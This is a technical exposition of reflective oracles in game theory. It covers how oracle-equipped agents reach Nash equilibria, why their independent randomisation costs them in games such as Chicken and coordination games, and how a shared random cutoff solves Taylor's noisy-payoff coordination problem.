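In Matching Pennies, let action 1 be heads. For the first player, who wants to match, E₁ outputs 1 with probability (s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1)/2, which simplifies to s₂. A similar calculation for the second player shows that E₂ outputs 1 with probability 1 − s₁. Two deterministic predictors have no consistent outcome in this game, but with any reflective oracle both programs choose heads with probability 1/2, because that is the only equilibrium.

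The usual argument for playing a Nash equilibrium depends on each player expecting the others to play their parts of it, and Aumann doubted that players always have grounds for this. These agents have the right expectations by construction, because E₁ runs the second player's actual program with the actual oracle. This requires a strong assumption about what the agents know. If W₁ contained a wrong description of the second player, the first agent would respond optimally to the wrong opponent, and the two agents' choices might not be an equilibrium.

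The theorem covers games in which each player moves once, without seeing what the others do. Wyeth and colleagues extend the approach to games that go on indefinitely, where players can observe some of what has happened before each move. A strategy in such a game gives a probability for each action after every possible history. For each player, the game and the other players together form an environment that an oracle machine can simulate, and Wyeth and colleagues prove that another oracle machine can play optimally in it. They use this result to build a Nash equilibrium, which they describe informally as "everyone assumes everyone else is playing a best response to this strategy profile". As in one-move games, the players know the game and each other's strategies from the start.

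### From equilibria back to oracles

Every reflective oracle produces a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium comes from some reflective oracle. To show the second claim, take an ordinary game with rational payoffs, where F just reports the players' actions and never consults the oracle. Choose any equilibrium, and fix in advance that the oracle answers yes to each player's query (Eᵢ, 1/2) with probability sᵢ. The stronger existence theorem in the previous section gives an oracle with these answers that is reflective on all other queries. The fixed answers are also correct by Theorem 4.1, because each Eᵢ depends only on what the other players do, and they are playing their parts in the equilibrium.

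Each of the three equilibria of Chicken, for example, can come from many different reflective oracles. Benya_Fallenstein explains that the solution for one game fixes only a small part of an oracle, which also has to answer questions about countless other games and programs.

The previous section described a game that has a player for each query, who chooses yes or no. The equilibria of this game give reflective oracles for a finite set of queries. The game needs more players than these because a machine can ask the same query more than once. Suppose a machine asks a query twice and outputs 1 only if both answers are yes. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the machine outputs 1 with probability x². One player's choice can't be used for both answers, because the answers would then always agree and the machine would output 1 with probability x.

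So each query also gets several *copy* players, one for each call that a machine might make. The copies choose independently of each other, but each has to choose yes with the same probability as the main player for that query. A game can impose this only through payoffs. Fallenstein and colleagues give each copy an opponent, called an auxiliary player, in a variant of Matching Pennies:

- The copy gets 1 if it makes the same choice as the auxiliary player, and 0 otherwise.
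- The auxiliary player gets 1 if it makes the same choice as the main player and the copy makes the opposite one, and 0 otherwise.

Let the main player choose yes with probability q and the copy with probability p. The auxiliary player expects q(1 − p) from choosing yes and p(1 − q) from choosing no, so choosing no is better by p − q. If p were greater than q, the auxiliary player would always choose no. The copy would do the same to match, so p would be 0, which can't be greater than q. If p were less than q, the auxiliary player and the copy would always choose yes, so p would be 1, which can't be less than q. Therefore, p equals q in equilibrium.

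With at most three calls per machine, each query needs one main player, three copies and three auxiliary players, so ten queries lead to a game with 70 players. Theorem 5.1 gives a second proof that reflective oracles exist for such finite sets, using Nash's theorem instead of the infinite-dimensional fixed-point theorem.

### A coordination game with three consistent outcomes

Matching Pennies has only one equilibrium, so the choice of oracle makes no difference to how the agents play it, but many games have several equilibria. Suppose two players each choose X or Y. Each player gets 1 if both choose X, 2 if both choose Y, and nothing if they choose differently. Both players want the same outcome, so a conflict of interest could not explain a failure to reach it.

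Dividing the payoffs by 2 puts them in the range from 0 to 1, so matching on X has utility 1/2 and matching on Y has utility 1. Let Y be action 1, and let s be the probability that the other player chooses Y. Choosing Y then has an expected utility of s, and choosing X has an expected utility of (1 − s)/2. The comparison machine outputs 1 with probability

(s − (1 − s)/2 + 1)/2 = (3s + 1)/4.

This equals 1/2 when s is 1/3. If the other player chooses Y with a probability above 1/3, the oracle must direct the agent to Y, and if the probability is below 1/3, to X. The same holds for the other player. If either player's probability is above 1/3, the other always chooses Y, and so the first always does too. If either is below 1/3, both always choose X by the same reasoning. Otherwise both probabilities are exactly 1/3, which makes each player indifferent and allows the oracle to randomise. There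 are therefore three consistent outcomes:

| Each player's probability of choosing Y | Probability that E outputs 1 | Each player's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the mixed equilibrium, there is a 4/9 chance that both players choose X, a 1/9 chance that both choose Y, and a 4/9 chance that they choose different actions. The average payoff is 4/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 2 = 2/3. Both players would do better if they both always chose X, and better still if they both always chose Y.

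All three outcomes come from reflective oracles, and the definition of a reflective oracle doesn't favor the best one. Take an oracle with which both players choose X. The first player's program includes a full description of the game, including the payoff of 2 for both choosing Y, but W₁(Y) changes only the first player's action. The second player's program still chooses X, so their actions don't match and the payoff is 0. E₁ therefore outputs 1 only a quarter of the time, and the oracle correctly answers no. The same is true for the second player. Each agent makes the best choice it can, given what the other does, but they get half the payoff they would get if both chose Y.

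A commenter on Fallenstein's 2014 post asked whether, in games with several equilibria, the choice between them gets "outsourced" to the oracle, and Benya_Fallenstein agreed. Wyeth and colleagues similarly describe the oracle as selecting a fixed point that all the players know. This removes one traditional difficulty with multiple equilibria, that Ann and Bob might have different ones in mind. If Ann used an oracle that favours X and Bob used one that favours Y, Ann would choose X, Bob would choose Y, and both would get nothing. Each player's oracle would be wrong about the opponent, although it would be right about agents who shared it. A common oracle prevents this, but only because the set-up assumes that someone has already chosen an equilibrium for this game and every other.

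A theory of good play would therefore need an extra rule for choosing among reflective oracles, and not every rule would help. *mirix stanford report* (Taylor, Richard, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) adapts trembling-hand equilibrium from game theory, adding a little noise to the oracle's answers and keeping only the equilibria that survive as the noise shrinks to zero. All three outcomes of the X and Y game would survive, because a small chance of an error by the other player doesn't give a player choosing X a reason to switch.

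### An agent that faces its own copy

In the coordination game, there is an oracle that leads the agents to the best outcome. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. In this game no oracle leads both players to cooperate, even when they run the same program, so that any reasoning that leads one to an action also leads the other to it.

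Dividing by 3 gives utilities of 2/3, 1/3, 1 and 0. Let action 1 be defection, and let s be the probability that the copy defects. Defecting then has an expected utility of s/3 + (1 − s), and cooperating has one of 2(1 − s)/3. The difference is 1/3 for every value of s, so E always outputs 1 with probability (1/3 + 1)/2 = 2/3. Any reflective oracle must therefore answer yes, so both programs always defect and get 1 each on the original scale.

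The cause is the way E compares actions. The world program contains the agent's code in two places, and W_A(a) replaces the output in only one of them. The other copy still calls the oracle. Suppose the oracle's answers led both programs to cooperate. E would then compare cooperating with a cooperative copy, which has utility 2/3, with defecting against a cooperative copy, which has utility 1. It would rank defection higher, even though the two programs always choose the same action when the oracle gives definite answers. The answer that led to cooperation would therefore be false about E. A comparison machine that replaced both outputs would rank cooperation higher, but it would implement a different decision theory from the causal one.

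Benya_Fallenstein confirmed that the agents defect in the symmetric prisoner's dilemma and added "I'm not advocating this as a desirable feature". Some philosophers think defecting is nonetheless right, since neither player can cause the other to cooperate. Others would say that the agent ignores important evidence, because if it learned that it had cooperated, it would have reason to expect its copy to cooperate too. An agent that follows evidential decision theory takes such evidence into account by choosing the action it would most like to learn it had taken.

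However, switching to evidential decision theory would not by itself change the result if the agent knew the oracle's probabilities. Taylor, Richard and colleagues point out that players' actions are independent in a Nash equilibrium, so causal and evidential comparisons agree. If an oracle made each copy cooperate half the time, on separate calls, an agent that learned it had cooperated would still expect its copy to cooperate with probability one half, and would get 1 on average. An agent that learned it had defected would expect the same of its copy and get 2 on average, so defecting would be better under both theories.

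Using identical programs can also limit which equilibria the agents can reach. When two different programs play Chicken, each has its own comparison machine, so the oracle can give answers that make one driver go and the other stop. Two exact copies make the same query, so they must go with the same probability, s. With the payoffs from the first section divided by 5, the expected utility is 1 − s for going and 0.8 − 0.6s for stopping, so E outputs 1 with probability 0.6 − 0.2s. This probability would be 0.4 if both drivers always went, and the oracle's answer would then make them stop, while if both always stopped it would be 0.6 and the answer would make them go. The only consistent value of s is one half. The oracle randomizes its answer to each driver independently, so they crash a quarter of the time.

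## Why the agents' actions are independent, and what that costs

The two copies playing Chicken sometimes crash because each makes its own call to the oracle, and the answers are independent. Fallenstein and colleagues assume this independence separately, since the conditions that make an oracle reflective don't require it. They treat different calls as independent events even when the query is the same. The assumption keeps the theory simple, but it rules out some joint outcomes that the agents would prefer.

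### Where the independence comes from

Each condition for reflectivity concerns a single query. Suppose an oracle answers yes half the time to Ann's query and half the time to Bob's. The two answers might always agree, always differ, or agree half the time, and the separate probabilities would be the same in each case. To tell these cases apart, we also need the probability that both answers are yes. With ten queries, it takes 1,023 numbers to give the probability of every combination of answers, but only ten to give the separate probabilities.

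The definition of a reflective oracle has to specify whether its answers to different queries are independent, because the behaviour of some machines depends on it. For example, suppose a machine makes both Ann's query and Bob's, and outputs 1 if the answers agree. Its probability of outputting 1 is 1 if the answers always agree, 0 if they always differ, and 1/2 if they are independent. The oracle also has to answer queries about this machine, so that probability must be well defined.

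The existence proof assumes that the oracle's answers are independent. Its lists give a separate probability for each query and each machine but don't record how often Ann and Bob both get a yes, so they cannot describe an oracle with correlated answers. The finite version of the proof also relies on independence, since its copy players supply independent samples with the main player's probability.

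The proof therefore shows that a consistent oracle with independent answers exists. It doesn't show that agents who predict each other must act independently, because Fallenstein and colleagues did not look for correlated oracles.

A program that needs the same answer twice can store the first one. In proofs where one program consults another's forecasts, Kusum has the program save each approximate forecast and reuse it when the same request recurs. But this only makes a program consistent with itself during a single run. For two agents to act on the same answer, both would have to read it from the same memory.

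### Knowing the probabilities but not the draw

An agent with the oracle can learn another agent's probabilities to any accuracy, but not how the other agent's random draw will turn out. In the coordination game from the previous section, one kind of reflective oracle makes each player choose Y with probability 1/3. The first player can learn this number by binary search. It can also run the second player's program, but that run makes a new call to the oracle, and the answer is independent of the one the real second player will get. If the simulated player chooses Y, the real one still chooses Y with probability 1/3.

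If the first player copies the simulated player, it chooses Y with probability 1/3, so the two real players match on Y 1/9 of the time and on X 4/9 of the time. The total, 5/9, is the same as if the first player had ignored the simulation and tossed a coin weighted the same way.

The players share the fixed point, which is the set of probabilities with which the oracle answers. Each driver in Chicken knows from this that the other will go with probability one half, but they can still both go and crash.

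### What the agents observe

So far the agents have had no information except their knowledge of the game. If they also observe something before they act, their actions are independent *given what they observe*. Let x₁ and x₂ be the two agents' observations and a₁ and a₂ their actions. Then

P(a₁, a₂ | x₁, x₂) = P(a₁ | x₁) × P(a₂ | x₂).

Brandenburger (2007), in *How Much Coordination is Possible via Correlation?*, uses this condition to express the idea that players choose independently even though they may see related signals. He shows that if the signals are independent too, so are the actions, so any correlation between the actions must come from correlation between the signals.

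The world program can toss coins, so it can provide correlated signals. In Chicken, it might toss a fair coin and show the result to both drivers. A driver who sees heads asks the oracle a different query from a driver who sees tails, so the oracle can give different answers. After heads, it can make the first driver go and the second stop, and after tails the reverse. Both sets of answers are correct, because each outcome is an equilibrium. The drivers' actions are then perfectly correlated, although the oracle still treats every call as independent. However, showing the drivers the coin doesn't guarantee correlation, because another reflective oracle could make them ignore it.

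Agents can also coordinate perfectly without observing anything, provided they don't need to randomise. If both players always choose Y, they both do so with probability 1 × 1, so the joint distribution of their actions is a product distribution. Their actions are independent even though they match, because each action is already certain and learning one gives no further information about the other.

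A shared signal can't replace communication entirely. Suppose Ann and Bob each toss a coin in private and then say yes or no. Adapting a theorem from quantum mechanics, Brandenburger shows that a signal that is independent of their private coins could never lead them to follow all of these rules:

- If both coins land heads, they never both say yes.
- If only Bob's coin lands heads, it never happens that Ann says yes and Bob says no.
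- If only Ann's coin lands heads, it never happens that Bob says yes and Ann says no.
- If both coins land tails, they sometimes both say yes.

By the last rule, there must be some value of the signal for which both might say yes after tails. With that signal, Bob must always say yes after heads, because otherwise Ann could say yes after tails while Bob said no. For the same reason, so must Ann. But then they both say yes when both coins land heads, which breaks the first rule. They could follow all four rules by talking after tossing their coins. Brandenburger notes that they could also do it without talking if they based their answers on measurements of two entangled quantum particles.

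### Three ways to miss a good outcome

Agents with a reflective oracle can miss a good outcome even when they don't randomise. In the coordination game, an oracle may lead both players to choose X, which gives each of them 1 instead of 2. Neither player randomises, so there is no randomness to correlate. The payoff is low because the oracle has selected a poor fixed point, and a different reflective oracle would lead the same two programs to choose Y.

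In the prisoner's dilemma, every reflective oracle leads both players to defect, so changing the oracle doesn't help. A shared coin doesn't help either, since each player does better by defecting whatever the coin shows. The players miss the better outcome, mutual cooperation, because each holds the other's action fixed when it compares its own actions.

Independent randomisation causes the problem in the traffic light case. The drivers would like exactly one of them to go, with an equal chance for each. Each would have reason to follow this arrangement, even holding the other's action fixed. But the arrangement isn't a product distribution, so no reflective oracle can produce it unless the drivers observe something that shows whose turn it is.

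These causes can overlap. In the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game, the players choose different actions 4/9 of the time and get 2/3 on average. If both acted on one shared draw that gave Y with probability 1/3, they would always match and would average 4/3. But an oracle that selects Y gives them 2 without any randomness, so the choice of fixed point matters more here than the independence of the draws.

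The same is true whenever all the players receive the same payoff and know what it is for each combination of actions. The expected payoff of any joint distribution is an average over combinations, so at least one combination gives a payoff at least as high. Players who can each be assigned their part in that combination don't need to randomise. *Buridan's ass in coordination games* notes that this also holds for players who are unsure of the payoffs but have a prior over them. But a shared coin can help them if they want to do well whatever the payoffs turn out to be.

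### The cost in a game of Chicken

Chicken shows how much the players lose from each cause. The following version has simpler numbers than the one in the first section, and the drivers choose between swerving and going straight:

| | Driver 2 swerves | Driver 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1 swerves** | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **Driver 1 goes straight** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |

A driver who swerves gets 2 whatever the other driver does. If the other driver swerves with probability p, going straight gives 3p on average, which equals 2 when p is 2/3. So in the mixed equilibrium each driver swerves 2/3 of the time, they crash 1/9 of the time, and each gets 2 on average, the same as if they always swerved.

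Suppose instead that someone could choose a single p for both drivers, who would still randomise independently. Each would then get

2p² + 2p(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p) = 5p − 3p²,

which is highest when p is 5/6. The drivers would crash only 1/36 of the time, and each would get 25/12, or about 2.08. But drivers who hold each other's behaviour fixed won't follow this policy. Against a driver who swerves 5/6 of the time, going straight pays 2.5 on average and swerving pays only 2.

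With a shared fair coin that decides who swerves and who goes straight, the drivers never crash and each gets 2.5:

| Policy | Chance that each driver swerves | Chance of a crash | Each driver's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed equilibrium | 2/3 | 1/9 | 2 |
| Best independent policy with the same p for both | 5/6 | 1/36 | 25/12 |
| Shared fair coin | 1/2 | 0 | 2.5 |

The mixed equilibrium falls short of the shared coin by 0.5. Of this, 1/12 comes from each driver holding the other's behaviour fixed. The remaining 5/12 comes from independent randomisation.

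This comparison requires both drivers to use the same probability. If their probabilities can differ, one driver can always go straight and the other always swerve. They then get 3 and 2, for a total of 5, the same as with the shared coin and the highest possible. In this version of the game, the coin therefore makes the result fairer than the pure equilibria but doesn't increase the total.

The coin also doesn't help unless each driver knows which driver it is. Two exact copies that see the same coin and have no other information make the same query, so the oracle can't use the coin to make one go straight and the other swerve.

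### How large the cost can be

In the first section's version of Chicken, independence lowers the total payoff as well. Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2012) analyse a game with the same payoffs in *On the Value of Correlation*. The best Nash equilibria have a total payoff of 6, while a correlated equilibrium has a total of 20/3, or about 6.67. In that equilibrium, a device picks one of the three crash-free outcomes with equal probability and tells each driver only that driver's own move.

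A driver told to go knows that the other has been told to stop, so going yields 5 and stopping yields 4. A driver told to stop doesn't know what the other will do, because this driver stops in two of the three outcomes and the other driver goes in one of those two. Stopping yields (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 on average and going yields (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5, so the driver has no reason to disobey.

This depends on keeping each instruction private. If the drivers could see that the device had told them both to stop, each would prefer to go. With a coin that both can see, the drivers have to play an equilibrium of Chicken after each result, so their average total can't exceed 6, the most any equilibrium gives. To get more, they need signals that are correlated but not identical.

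Ashlagi and colleagues measure the benefit of correlation by dividing the highest total payoff in any correlated equilibrium by the highest total in any Nash equilibrium. For this game the ratio is 10/9. The ratio uses the best Nash equilibrium, so it excludes any loss from a poor choice of fixed point. It also excludes losses like those in the prisoner's dilemma, because players in a correlated equilibrium still treat each other's strategies as fixed. It therefore measures only the loss from randomising independently.

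In games with two players, two actions each and no negative payoffs, the ratio is never above 4/3. Games like this version of Chicken can get arbitrarily close to it. If we replace the 5 with x and the 4 with x − 1, the ratio is 4x/(3(x + 1)) for large enough x, so it is 1.32 when x is 99. But if there is a third player, or if one of two players has a third action, the ratio has no upper limit. The loss is zero in some games, such as the version of Chicken with payoffs of 2 and 3, but it is not guaranteed to be small in general.

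*Extreme Equilibria* (Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv, 2026) shows that, in almost all games, whether correlation can improve a Nash equilibrium depends on how many players randomise. If three or more do, the equilibrium is an average of two other correlated equilibria. For any goal that is an average over outcomes, such as total payoff, one of those two then does better than the original unless they tie.

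The reason is easiest to see with three players who have two actions each. If all three randomise in a Nash equilibrium, all eight combinations of actions have positive probability. A correlated equilibrium has to satisfy at most six linear conditions, one for each action of each player, and its probabilities must add up to 1. By a standard result about linear systems, a correlated equilibrium that isn't an average of others gives positive probability to at most seven combinations. This Nash equilibrium does so for eight, so it must be an average of others. With two players there are only four combinations and the limit is five, so this argument doesn't apply. Earlier authors had proved that two-player Nash equilibria are never averages of other correlated equilibria, at least for almost all games.

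Not all of this improvement is due to correlation, since the better correlated equilibrium may be another Nash equilibrium with less randomness. Agents could then reach it with a different reflective oracle and no shared signal. An improvement in the total may also leave some players worse off. Rudov and colleagues need more players to randomise to guarantee an improvement for everyone, although the number grows slowly with the size of the game. They also describe games in which correlation can give every player more than any Nash equilibrium does, and choosing a different oracle would not be enough to achieve those payoffs.

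Independence is a particular disadvantage for a team that has to be unpredictable. *Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) describes a version of Matching Pennies in which Ada and Bertrand play against an opponent called the Devil. The team wins if all three show the same side of the coin. The Devil knows the team's strategy but not the results of its random draws. If Ada and Bertrand randomise independently, the best they can guarantee is a 1/4 chance of winning. If they share a coin that the Devil can't see, they can always match each other and win half the time. Adding a third teammate lowers the best guaranteed chance to 1/8 with independent draws but leaves it at 1/2 with a shared coin.

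Suppose all three players in the two-member version are agents with a reflective oracle. In one equilibrium, each player tosses a fair coin and the team wins 1/4 of the time. In the other equilibria, Ada and Bertrand always show the same side and the Devil shows the other, so the team never wins. Neither teammate can help by switching alone, because the two would no longer match. So depending on the oracle, the team can do worse than independence requires, but it can't win more than 1/4 of the time.

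The team can benefit even if it shares its randomness only in part. Brice and colleagues also study three teammates where each pair shares a random number but no number is available to all three. The best strategy wins about 27.8% of the time, compared with 25% if one pair matches perfectly and the third player guesses. In that strategy, each player shows heads if both numbers they can see are above a certain cutoff, and tails otherwise.

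### One policy queried twice

Independent draws can cause trouble even when there is only one agent. Suppose an environment queries an agent's policy twice, with the same information each time, and pays 1 if the two actions match and 0 if they don't. If the policy chooses action A with probability p and action B otherwise, the average payment is

p² + (1 − p)².

The expected reward is 1 if the agent always chooses A or always chooses B, but only 1/2 if it chooses each half the time. In ordinary game theory, if two actions each give a reward of 1, tossing a coin between them also gives 1. Here a coin toss lowers the expected reward because the environment samples a new action each time it queries the policy. If the environment made ten queries and gave a reward of 1 only when all ten actions matched, a policy that chose each action half the time would get 1/512 on average.

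A reflective oracle doesn't always prevent this. If the agent holds one of the two actions fixed while it chooses the other, A yields p and B yields 1 − p. The consistent values of p are 0, 1/2 and 1, so the oracle may well select 1/2.

Abram Demski, who works on decision theory, has called reflective oracles "annoyingly realist about probability". An agent modelled with them can take different actions in exactly the same state of information. On the opposing view, an agent in a given state takes one definite action, and the probabilities only describe someone's uncertainty about which action that is. On that view, the environment should draw a complete policy once, with a definite action for each situation, and use it for every query. The two actions would then always match, and a policy drawn at random would earn the full payment.

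Game theorists draw a similar distinction for players who forget. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) uses the term *absentmindedness* for a player who can't remember whether they have been in the same situation before. A policy that an environment queries twice is in this position. Such a player can pick a complete plan at random before the game starts (a *mixed strategy*) or randomise afresh at each decision (a *behavioural strategy*). Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two methods are equivalent for players who remember everything they have seen and done. This equivalence fails for players who forget, and a reflective oracle randomises afresh at each decision.

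Drawing a plan in advance isn't obviously the better model. *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2026) argues that mixed strategies are a poor fit for forgetful players, because a player has to remember the draw to follow the plan. The same argument applies to two computers in different places that run the same program. If they have no record in common, nothing makes their random draws agree. A single draw is a reasonable assumption, however, for a player that can store the draw where it will find it later.

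In the matching game, the agent can avoid the problem by never randomising. It loses that option if an opponent would take advantage of a predictable choice. *Cached correlated randomization* describes a game, due to Wichardt, in which two copies of Alice each go to one of two coffee shops. Alice gets 5 if the copies meet. But if Bob goes to the shop where they meet, she loses 1 and he gains 1. Let each copy go to the first shop with probability p, and let Bob go there with probability b. Alice then gets, on average,

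(5 − b)p² + (4 + b)(1 − p)².

Whatever Bob does, this is highest when p is 0 or 1, so Alice does best to send both copies to the same shop. Bob then does best to go there too, but in that case Alice would rather have sent both copies to the other shop. So if we treat the two copies as a single player who chooses p, the game has no Nash equilibrium. When b is 1/2, sending both copies to either shop is best for Alice, but a policy halfway between the two is worse. Her best policies therefore don't form a convex set, so the fixed-point argument for an equilibrium fails.

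With a shared coin, the copies would always meet, Bob would find them half the time, and Alice would get 4.5 on average. If the copies are separate agents with a reflective oracle, the game has equilibria. In one, both copies and Bob always go to the first shop, and Alice gets 4. She would get 5 if both copies moved to the second shop, but each copy holds the other's choice fixed, and a copy that moved alone would miss the meeting. In another equilibrium, both copies and Bob choose at random, and Alice gets only 2.25. Holding the other copy's action fixed therefore lowers Alice's payoff in this game, but it also gives her a stable way to play. If the copies chose their policy jointly and still couldn't correlate their draws, no policy would be stable.

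### When independent draws help

Now suppose the environment gives a reward of 1 if the two actions differ. With independent draws, the average reward is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of A, and this is at most 1/2. The agent does better by choosing whichever action the other draw is less likely to produce, so the only consistent value of p is 1/2, and every reflective oracle leads the agent to the maximum. But if the environment draws one action and uses it for both queries, the actions never differ and the agent gets no reward.

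The same problem arises when two identical robots meet in a corridor and have to pass on different sides. If they can detect a failure and try again, and each draws independently, the probability that they are still stuck after ten attempts is 1 in 1,024. With a single shared draw on each attempt, they make the same move every time and never pass.

*Application of the EWL protocol to decision problems with imperfect recall* (2010) states that forgetful players can reach some outcomes only with a mixed strategy and others only with a behavioural one. An absentminded player who wants to take the same action each time, with A and B equally likely, needs a mixed strategy, which makes one random draw in advance. The player can take different actions in the same situation only with a behavioural strategy, which makes a fresh draw each time.

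In the game that rewards different actions, the copies would do best by differing every time, but neither method achieves this. To always differ, they need different information, such as labels that make one "left" and the other "right". With such labels, they wouldn't need to randomise. Independent draws are therefore most useful to agents that nothing else distinguishes.

Brice and colleagues point out other reasons to keep sources of randomness apart in computer systems. Shared randomness can weaken privacy, create unintended channels of communication, or break a protocol that relies on independent draws.

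Even in Chicken, sharing a draw can be worse than randomising independently. In the version with payoffs of 2 and 3, two exact copies that act on the same draw either both swerve or both go straight, so they can't average more than 2 each. If they draw independently and each swerves with probability 5/6, they average 25/12 each, because sometimes only one of them swerves.

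## A coordination game that independent randomisation cannot solve

When players share the same payoff and know what each combination of actions is worth, they don't need to randomise, so the independence of an oracle's answers doesn't hurt them. Jessica Taylor's *Buridan's ass in coordination games* (2018) shows that it can hurt them if they see the payoffs slightly differently. Even if two players want the same outcome and agree on a plan in advance, they can't guarantee a good result for every possible payoff unless they share a random number.

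### Two players with noisy readings

Two players each choose X or Y. If both choose X, each gets 1. If both choose Y, each gets u, a number between 0 and 2. If they choose differently, they get nothing. The players can talk before u is settled but not afterwards. If both could see u exactly, they would agree to choose X when u is below 1 and Y otherwise, and each would always get max(1, u).

In Taylor's game, neither player sees u. Each gets a separate reading of it, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between u − ε and u + ε, where ε is small. If ε is 0.01 and u is 1.3, both readings are close to 1.3 and both players choose Y. But if u is exactly 1, each reading is as likely to be below 1 as above it. The players then choose differently half the time and get an average payoff of 0.5, although they would have got 1 by agreeing on either action.

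More accurate readings make this failure rarer but no less severe. If ε is 0.0001, the plan goes wrong only when u is within 0.0001 of 1, but at u = 1 the players still average 0.5. Moving the cutoff doesn't help. Suppose they choose Y only for readings above 1.2. When u is 1.2, they match half the time and average 0.55, although they could have had 1.2.

### Why every independent plan fails somewhere

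Taylor's Claim 1 is that if the players choose independently given their readings, no plan can guarantee them more than max(1, u) − 0.5 for every u. The claim covers plans in which the players toss their own coins.

Let p(u) be the first player's probability of choosing Y when the true payoff is u, averaged over the possible readings. The noise makes p(u) continuous, even if the player's plan has a sharp cutoff. If u rises by a small amount d, the range of possible readings, which has length 2ε, shifts up by d. A fraction d/(2ε) of the old range leaves at the bottom and an equal fraction enters at the top, so p(u) changes by at most d/(2ε). With ε = 0.01, for example, raising u by 0.001 changes p(u) by at most 0.05.

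There are now three possibilities:

- **p(0) is at least 1/2.** When u is 0, the players get nothing if the first player chooses Y and at most 1 if that player chooses X. They average at most 0.5, and max(1, u) is 1.
- **p(2) is at most 1/2.** When u is 2, the players get at most 2 if the first player chooses Y and at most 1 otherwise. They average at most 1.5, and max(1, u) is 2.
- **p(0) is below 1/2 and p(2) is above it.** Since p(u) is continuous, it equals 1/2 for some u in between. At that u, the second player matches the first exactly half the time, whatever the second player does. They average at most half of max(1, u), and since max(1, u) is at least 1, they lose at least 0.5.

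Only the last case uses independence. If the second player could see how the first player's coin landed, the two could match more than half the time.

The simple plan with a cutoff at 1 comes very close to this limit. With ε = 0.01, its largest loss over all u is about 0.50003, so a more elaborate independent plan could reduce the worst-case loss only very slightly.

### The ass and the tree

Buridan's ass stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan’s Principle*, derives the starvation from continuity. An ass that starts at either bale stays there. If its position after any given time depends continuously on where it started, some starting points leave it between the bales even after enough time to starve. Lamport concludes that no continuous mechanism can always make a definite choice within a fixed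 time based on an input with a continuous range of values. Random vibrations don't change this. They stop anyone from deliberately balancing a ball on a knife edge, but they are as likely to keep a randomly placed ball from falling as to make it fall.

Taylor's players always choose in time. But somewhere between the cases where the first player chooses X and the cases where it chooses Y, it chooses at random, so the second player can't reliably match it.

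Another of Lamport's examples suggests a way out. A driver approaching a tree in the middle of the road has to pass it on one side or the other. A driver who can't slow down will hit the tree from some starting positions. But if the driver can stop in time, the car can avoid the tree because it can move in two dimensions, so its position can vary continuously from the left of the tree to the right through points in front of it.

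A shared random draw also lets the players move gradually from always choosing X to always choosing Y while matching at every stage. They can both choose Y 10% of the time and both choose X otherwise, then do the same with Y at 50% and 90%. With separate draws, any gradual move passes through a point where they match only half the time.

### A cutoff that both players draw together

Suppose both players also see a number R, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and has no connection with u. They use it to set a common cutoff:

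cutoff = 1 − √ε + 2√ε × R.

Each player chooses Y if their own reading is above the cutoff and X if not. Taylor describes the same plan using a probability of choosing Y, f(v) = (v − (1 − √ε))/(2√ε), which rises linearly with the reading v. Each player chooses Y when R is below f(v).

With ε = 0.01, the cutoff is drawn uniformly from 0.9 to 1.1. The players choose differently only if it falls between their two readings. The readings are at most 0.02 apart, so the probability of this is at most 0.02/0.2, or 10%. In general, the probability is at most 2ε/(2√ε) = √ε.

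Claim 2 is that this plan gives the players at least max(1, u) − 2√ε − ε on average, whatever u is. If u is at least 1 + √ε + ε, both readings are at or above the highest possible cutoff, so both players choose Y and get u. If u is between 1 and that value, matching gives at least 1 and happens with probability at least 1 − √ε, so the players average at least 1 − √ε. This is less than 2√ε + ε below u, because u is less than 1 + √ε + ε.

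Taylor's proof mistakenly extends this second argument to u below 1, where matching on Y gives a payoff of less than 1. But the bound still holds. If u is at most 1 − √ε − ε, neither reading is above the lowest possible cutoff, so both players choose X and get the full 1. If u is between that value and 1, matching on Y gives them at most √ε + ε less than matching on X. They choose differently with probability at most √ε, and then lose 1. The expected loss is therefore again at most 2√ε + ε.

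| Noise ε | Most the players can lose with the shared number | Least they must risk losing without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.497 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0201 | 0.5 |

The actual losses are smaller than these bounds. With ε = 0.01, the largest average loss is about 0.047, when u is near 1.05.

The square root comes from a trade-off. Suppose the cutoff ranges from 1 − w to 1 + w. A larger w makes it less likely that the cutoff falls between the two readings, since that probability is at most ε/w. But it also means the players sometimes both choose an action that is worse by up to w + ε. The sum of these two bounds, ε/w + w + ε, is smallest when w is √ε.

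A commenter, Dagon, asked why the players couldn't just agree on R = 0.5 beforehand. That would fix the cutoff at 1, which is the plan that fails when u is 1. Any other fixed value of R fails at some other u. Dagon argued that a random R must therefore be no better, since it always takes some particular value. Taylor replied that the guarantee is about the average over R for each u. Only a few values of R are bad for any given u, so the players do well on average if R doesn't depend on u.

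### More players and more actions

Taylor extends the method to any game in which all the players receive the same payoff and each sees a slightly inaccurate table of what each combination of actions is worth. Each entry can be wrong by up to ε. A cutoff no longer works, because there may be many combinations to choose from, so the players draw a combination at random and favour the better ones:

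1. Each player gives every combination in their own table a weight of exp(c × payoff), where c is a number they have agreed on, and scales the weights so that they add up to 1. This is called a *softmax*. If c is 5, a combination worth 1 is about 148 times as likely as one worth 0.
2. Each player lays the combinations end to end on a line from 0 to 1, in an agreed order. The length of each segment is the combination's probability.
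3. Each player finds the segment that contains the shared number R and plays their own part in that combination.

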